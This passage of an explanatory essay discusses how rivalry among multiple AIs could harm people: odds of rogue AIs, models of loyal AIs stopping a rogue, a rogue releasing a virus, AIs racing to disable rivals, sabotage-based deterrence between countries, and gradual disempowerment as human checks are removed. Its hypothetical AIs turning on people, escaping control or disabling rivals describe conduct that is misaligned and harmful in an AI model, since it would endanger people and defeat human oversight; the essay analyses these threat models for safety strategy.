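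Tuch's reply seems right as a matter of law, but shareholders still gain if the company is slightly disloyal and nobody finds out. The family can read the trust's accounts, whereas a customer who paid $40 too much for a sofa has nothing to compare the price with. Enforcing a duty of loyalty for AI agents would therefore require someone to test them, perhaps by sending the same request through several companies' agents and comparing the results over thousands of deals. Yang and Nyarko think the shareholder objection is weaker for a mediator like theirs, which serves two people in a single transaction and doesn't make money from what they reveal. That depends on the company not starting to sell this information, and the private limits of millions of buyers and sellers would be very valuable.

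Even a perfectly loyal agent has no duty to third parties. If a homeowner's agent and a builder's agent agree on night work, for example, neither has to consider the neighbours.

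## When rivalry between AIs harms people without collusion

A homeowner's agent and a builder's agent can hurt the neighbours by making a deal. AIs can also hurt people by competing or fighting, even if none of them colludes and most are loyal. Preventing collusion is therefore not enough to make balancing safe.

### How many AIs turn on people

Suppose a country depends on five equally powerful AIs, and each has a 10 per cent chance of turning on people. The table shows how likely one, most or all of them are to do so. In the middle column, a flaw common to all five has a 5 per cent chance of turning them together. Otherwise, each has about a 5.3 per cent chance of turning by itself, which keeps its total risk at 10 per cent.

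| How many turn | Independently | Partly from a common flaw | All together or not at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one | 41% | 28% | 10% |
| At least three | 0.9% | 5% | 10% |
| All five | 0.001% | 5% | 10% |

If each AI had a 10 per cent chance of going rogue, a country with only one AI would face a 10 per cent risk of disaster. With five independent AIs, the risk would be about four times as high if a single rogue could cause a disaster. But if a disaster took at least three rogues, because the loyal AIs would defeat any smaller group, the risk would be less than a tenth of the risk with one AI. Extra AIs therefore help only if a loyal majority can stop a rogue in time.

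The middle column is probably the most realistic, since leading models' errors overlap. In that case, adding AIs can't bring the risk from a rogue majority below 5 per cent, because the common flaw affects the new ones too. Adding AIs also increases the risk from a lone rogue, and with 20 AIs the chance that at least one goes rogue is 68 per cent.

### What it takes to stop a rogue

The online essay *"Redundant" AI alignment* presents a simple model of whether loyal AIs can stop a rogue. In it, each AI has a certain strength, and the rogue gets away if it is stronger than whatever the others can bring against it.

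For example, suppose a rogue AI has a strength of 3 and three loyal AIs have a strength of 2 each. If the loyal AIs can't work together, only the strongest of them counts, and the rogue wins by 3 to 2. If they combine their strength perfectly, they win by 6 to 3. Teams usually lose some strength to poor coordination, so a more realistic model might divide their total by the square root of the team's size. That leaves about 3.5, which is still just enough to win. But if escaping is so much easier than catching that the defenders' strength counts for only half, it falls to about 1.7 and the rogue wins.

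The essay then runs this model many times with different guesses about teamwork and about how much easier it is to escape than to catch. Each AI has, on average, a 5 per cent chance of going rogue. While the AIs' strengths are still fairly close, the risk of catastrophe is at most 15 per cent in 95 per cent of the runs with ten AIs, and at most 1 per cent in 95 per cent of the runs with 200. When their strengths differ much more, risks above 10 per cent remain quite likely even with 200 AIs.

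AIs could become this unequal in strength if each improvement multiplies an AI's ability, because an AI that happens to get several improvements early will pull far ahead. The model's exact percentages depend on guesses, and it leaves out flaws the AIs share and rogue AIs that help each other. It is more useful for showing that a large number of AIs does not make up for one that is far stronger than the rest.

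Equal strength may not be enough either if attacking is much easier than defending. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a rogue AI that secretly prepares a deadly, contagious virus and releases it. Even if loyal AIs were cleverer than the rogue and designed a vaccine quickly, people would still need months or years to test it, manufacture it and give it to everyone. The rogue could release more viruses in the meantime.

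Defence may have better prospects in computer security. Imagine a program with 100 hidden flaws. If an attacker and a defender each find one at random, there is only a 1 in 100 chance that they found the same one. But a defender that finds and fixes all 100 leaves the attacker with nothing to use. So attackers have the advantage when both sides do little searching, but may lose it to defenders as both search more. AI that makes searching for flaws much easier could therefore help defenders, provided they install the fixes before attackers find the same flaws.

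A loyal AI has to obey the law, while a rogue can steal money and break into computers. But loyal AIs can work openly with the police and with the owners of the systems they protect, and they can start preparing before any rogue exists.

### One superintelligence or several

In a draft paper, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue that several superintelligences would probably be safer for people than one. They call the question of how many there will be the *polarity problem*. (Goldstein also helped develop the proposal to give AIs legal rights.)

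Their argument starts with a world in which only 10 per cent of AIs share human values. If one AI defeats all the others, there is a 10 per cent chance that it is on people's side. If many AIs survive, about a tenth of them will almost certainly be on people's side. People might also form a coalition with some of the others, as small countries do in international politics.

This argument works only if the AIs' values are independent. If every developer uses the same flawed training method, even a large population of AIs could easily contain no loyal ones. If a tenth of them were loyal, they might still be too weak to protect people from the rest, especially if the rest agreed to divide the world among themselves.

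Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein raise another danger, that people could become a "civilian casualty" of a long war between AIs. Having loyal AIs on one side might not save them. The philosophers still tentatively favour having several AIs, but accept that the answer could change if such wars are likely. Gambling once on a single AI's values might then be safer than living through repeated wars.

Most of their paper asks whether several superintelligences would survive in the first place. In their basic model, the first powerful AI wants to disable its rivals before they can interfere with its plans, and the second tries to prepare a defence. The first AI wins if:

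attack time < delay + defence time

The delay is how far the second AI is behind the first. Suppose the delay is 60 days, an attack takes 6 days to prepare and a defence takes 3. The leader can attack on day 6, but the second AI won't have a defence ready until day 63. If the delay is instead 15 days and an attack takes 30, the second AI has its defence ready on day 18, before the leader can attack on day 30, and both AIs survive.

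In this model, how quickly AIs become powerful doesn't matter, as long as both take equally long. But if attack and defence take the same time to prepare, any delay between the two AIs is enough for the leader to win. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein show that someone who expects a delay of months and an attack time of days might reasonably put the chance that only one AI survives at 92 per cent or more.

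The AIs can then choose whether to attack. A leader may hold back if failure would bring retaliation or the loss of valuable trade. It has another reason for caution if it doesn't know that it is the leader, because attacking could leave it undefended against a rival about to strike. More opponents also make success less likely. If an AI has an independent 90 per cent chance of defeating each rival, it has only a 12 per cent chance of defeating all 20.

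Two AIs that survive this race balance each other, but people may have no power in that balance. Bengio and colleagues argue that agreements tend to last when neither side can be sure of winning a fight, as with two countries that have nuclear weapons. An AI that is useful but still weak might keep a bargain with people only until it is strong enough to break it. A predator that eats all its prey will starve, but developers design AIs to do people's work, so the AIs may not need people. Bengio and colleagues therefore think an invasive species is a better comparison, because it can take over a habitat without needing the species already there.

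They prefer a checker with no goals of its own. It would estimate how likely an AI agent's proposed action is to cause harm, and block the action if the risk were too high. It would have no reason to compete with people or bargain with the agent. But developers would have to show that a very capable system can lack goals.

### How close the rivals are, and what could separate them

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) of the Center for AI Safety cite an estimate by Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney that the United States and China were probably only months apart in AI. The gap is similar in late 2026. The best models that anyone can download are Chinese, and they are some months behind the strongest American ones. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are all near the frontier, so no company is clearly too far ahead for the others to catch. But released models are an imperfect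 guide to these gaps, because a developer can keep a stronger one for its own use.

In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model, a delay of a few months is short only if an attack takes longer to prepare. If AIs could prepare a decisive attack in days, today's near-equality would give people very little protection.

The gap could also widen suddenly. Hendrycks and Khoja worry about an *intelligence recursion*, in which AIs take over AI research completely and each generation designs the next. The country that started this first might then pull far ahead before its rivals could respond. They quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wrote that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage".

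Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, described a slower version of this problem in a December 2025 essay. He argued that economies of scale erode balances of power. If an organisation that doubles in size can do more than twice as much, the largest keeps pulling ahead. He also worried that powers meant to check each other may merge. For instance, a government might come to depend on AI from a company it is supposed to regulate, leaving neither with much reason to restrain the other.

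He proposes spreading technology more widely, so that smaller players can keep up, and developing technology that helps people defend themselves. Spreading technology might also slow the divergence that, in the strength model, makes large numbers of AIs ineffective.

But spreading a dangerous technology gives more people the chance to cause a catastrophe. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) warns that widespread access to AIs with expert skills in hacking and virology would make it easier for rogue actors to do so. Suppose each owner of a certain AI has a 1 in 1,000 chance of using it to start a pandemic in a given year, through malice or by accident. The yearly risk of a pandemic is then 0.3 per cent with three owners and 63 per cent with 1,000, even though almost all of them are careful and well-meaning.

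Buterin's two remedies therefore depend on each other. Wide access to AI that finds and repairs software flaws could make everybody safer, but giving the same access to AI that designs viruses is much harder to justify until people can detect outbreaks early and produce vaccines quickly. Governments and developers could spread the defensive tools first, but a general-purpose model may be able to both repair software and design viruses, and anyone who can download it can try to remove its restrictions.

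### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang want rival countries to keep each other from building superintelligence. They call their plan *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, after mutual assured destruction, the standoff between countries with nuclear weapons. If one country seemed close to using superintelligence to dominate the others, the others would disable its project through covert sabotage, cyberattacks or, if those failed, strikes on its data centres.

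The plan is to use rivalry to slow AI development. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that mutual deterrence holds back both sides, whereas each side in a race speeds up to stay ahead.

Unlike nuclear deterrence, the plan relies on stopping a project before it succeeds rather than retaliating afterwards. Hendrycks and Khoja think countries already have the means to do this. The most advanced AI requires data centres that are hard to put underground because they are so large and give off so much heat. Most AI companies have weak security, and the supply of advanced chips depends on a few vulnerable links.

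*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) explains that deterrence through sabotage requires developers to have enough security to stop criminals and terrorists from stealing their models, but not enough to stop rival governments from watching and sabotaging them. A company that improved its security for good reasons could therefore weaken the deterrent. According to *Against racing to AGI*, if AIs became so good at repairing software that cyberattacks no longer worked, countries might have to enforce the arrangement by threatening missile strikes, which would be dangerously unstable.

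Countries also need to know what their rivals are doing. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that spies can count chips and data centres but may miss a better algorithm. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with R1, a strong model that had cost much less to develop than its American competitors. A government could also make the opposite mistake and sabotage a rival's harmless cloud-computing project because the rival had bought a lot of chips. If each side fears the other is about to attack, both have a reason to strike first.

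Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without their plan. They propose inspections, regular talks and an agreed series of responses, starting with mild ones, which should make mistakes less likely. They are probably right that frightened governments would consider sabotage anyway. Still, a government with prepared plans and a public commitment to use them may act sooner on bad information than one without either.

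Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the research organisation RAND question whether the threat of sabotage would deter anyone. A country whose project is sabotaged loses no more than one that gives up its project voluntarily. If sabotage works 80 per cent of the time, a country that continues has a 20 per cent chance of getting superintelligence first, while one that stops has none. Continuing therefore looks better unless the sabotage also leads to something worse, such as a wider war.

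In response, Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the threat of attack would help even if a rival kept going. The rival would have to spend money on protection instead of research, and might avoid the methods most likely to provoke an attack, such as fully automated AI research. If it ignored every warning, others would at least learn how determined it was. They hope to delay superintelligence for some years while countries develop a more reliable system of inspections, which is a more believable aim than preventing it indefinitely.

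The people most at risk from a failure might have no say in the plan. According to AI Frontiers, the plan includes building data centres in remote places so that attacks would not kill civilians, but this would not protect civilians if the war spread. Countries without strong AI programmes may add to the danger. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that Russia, for example, might prefer a preventive war if it could not disrupt its rivals' projects or steal their models.

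Two of Rehman's co-authors, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, have also proposed ways to keep the peace without threatening preventive attacks. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States, regardless of who gets ahead, to make its AI industry harder to disrupt and prepare defences against AI-enabled weapons. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr also recommends mutual restraint and reassuring rivals. If a country can survive falling behind for a while, it has less reason to panic when a rival advances. But these proposals offer little protection if the first superintelligence can defeat every defence.

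### Competition that leaves people out

People might lose control even if no AI attacks anyone and no country goes to war. Jan Kulveit and colleagues called this *gradual disempowerment* in 2025. They argued that AIs could replace people in one role after another until institutions no longer depended on people or served human interests.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) summarises how they expect this to happen. In the economy, AIs replace workers and then the people who make business decisions. In culture, AI-made material increasingly shapes what people believe and want. In politics, AIs run an efficient bureaucracy that leaves citizens no real way to take part.

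Competition could push companies to remove human checks on their AIs. Suppose two companies run waterworks for towns. At the first, engineers approve every important decision an AI makes, which adds 3 per cent to the bill. The second lets its AI decide alone. If the water seems equally good, towns will tend to choose the cheaper company, and the first will have to drop its engineers or lose its customers. Either way, the towns lose the engineers' checks, even though the two AIs haven't colluded and both may be doing exactly what their owners want.

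This process could begin while people are still involved. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) argues that people will probably compete with teams of humans and AIs before they compete with AIs working alone. If the humans on these teams rely on AI in ways that distort their judgement, the teams' work may drift from what people value. The teams could still displace people working alone if they are cheaper or more capable.

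People would also lose some of their power to object. The steelworkers in Galbraith's account could win shorter hours by striking because the mills needed them. A strike puts much less pressure on employers if AIs can do the work. A government that depends on its citizens' labour and taxes has a practical reason to listen to them, and that reason weakens if AIs produce most of the country's wealth.

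One reply is that if each person had a loyal AI, it could help them prevent this by explaining where a policy was leading and what to do about it. But the most powerful AIs will probably work for companies and governments. An AI can serve a company faithfully while helping it replace its staff, and a citizen's own AI may have far fewer resources to resist.

Jedlička replies differently, arguing that the theory underestimates how people react. The theory includes many processes that make the problem worse but hardly any that slow it down. But people interpret what is happening to them, form movements and demand new laws. Jedlička argues that invention does not determine use, borrowing the historian Alex Roland's image of technology opening a door that people decide whether to go through.

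The waterworks case supports this up to a point. If a law required every company to have engineers approve important decisions, neither company could undercut the other by dropping its engineers. Towns would pay 3 per cent more and keep the human check. Such a law is harder to keep when foreign companies can ignore it, or when a government believes that a rival army will act faster without human approval. Voters and workers also have more power to demand such laws now than they would after AIs had replaced most workers.

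Resistance could also harm people. Jedlička thinks the expectation of very powerful AI might cause major social conflict before anyone builds it, and that conflict could hurt people even if they kept control of the technology.
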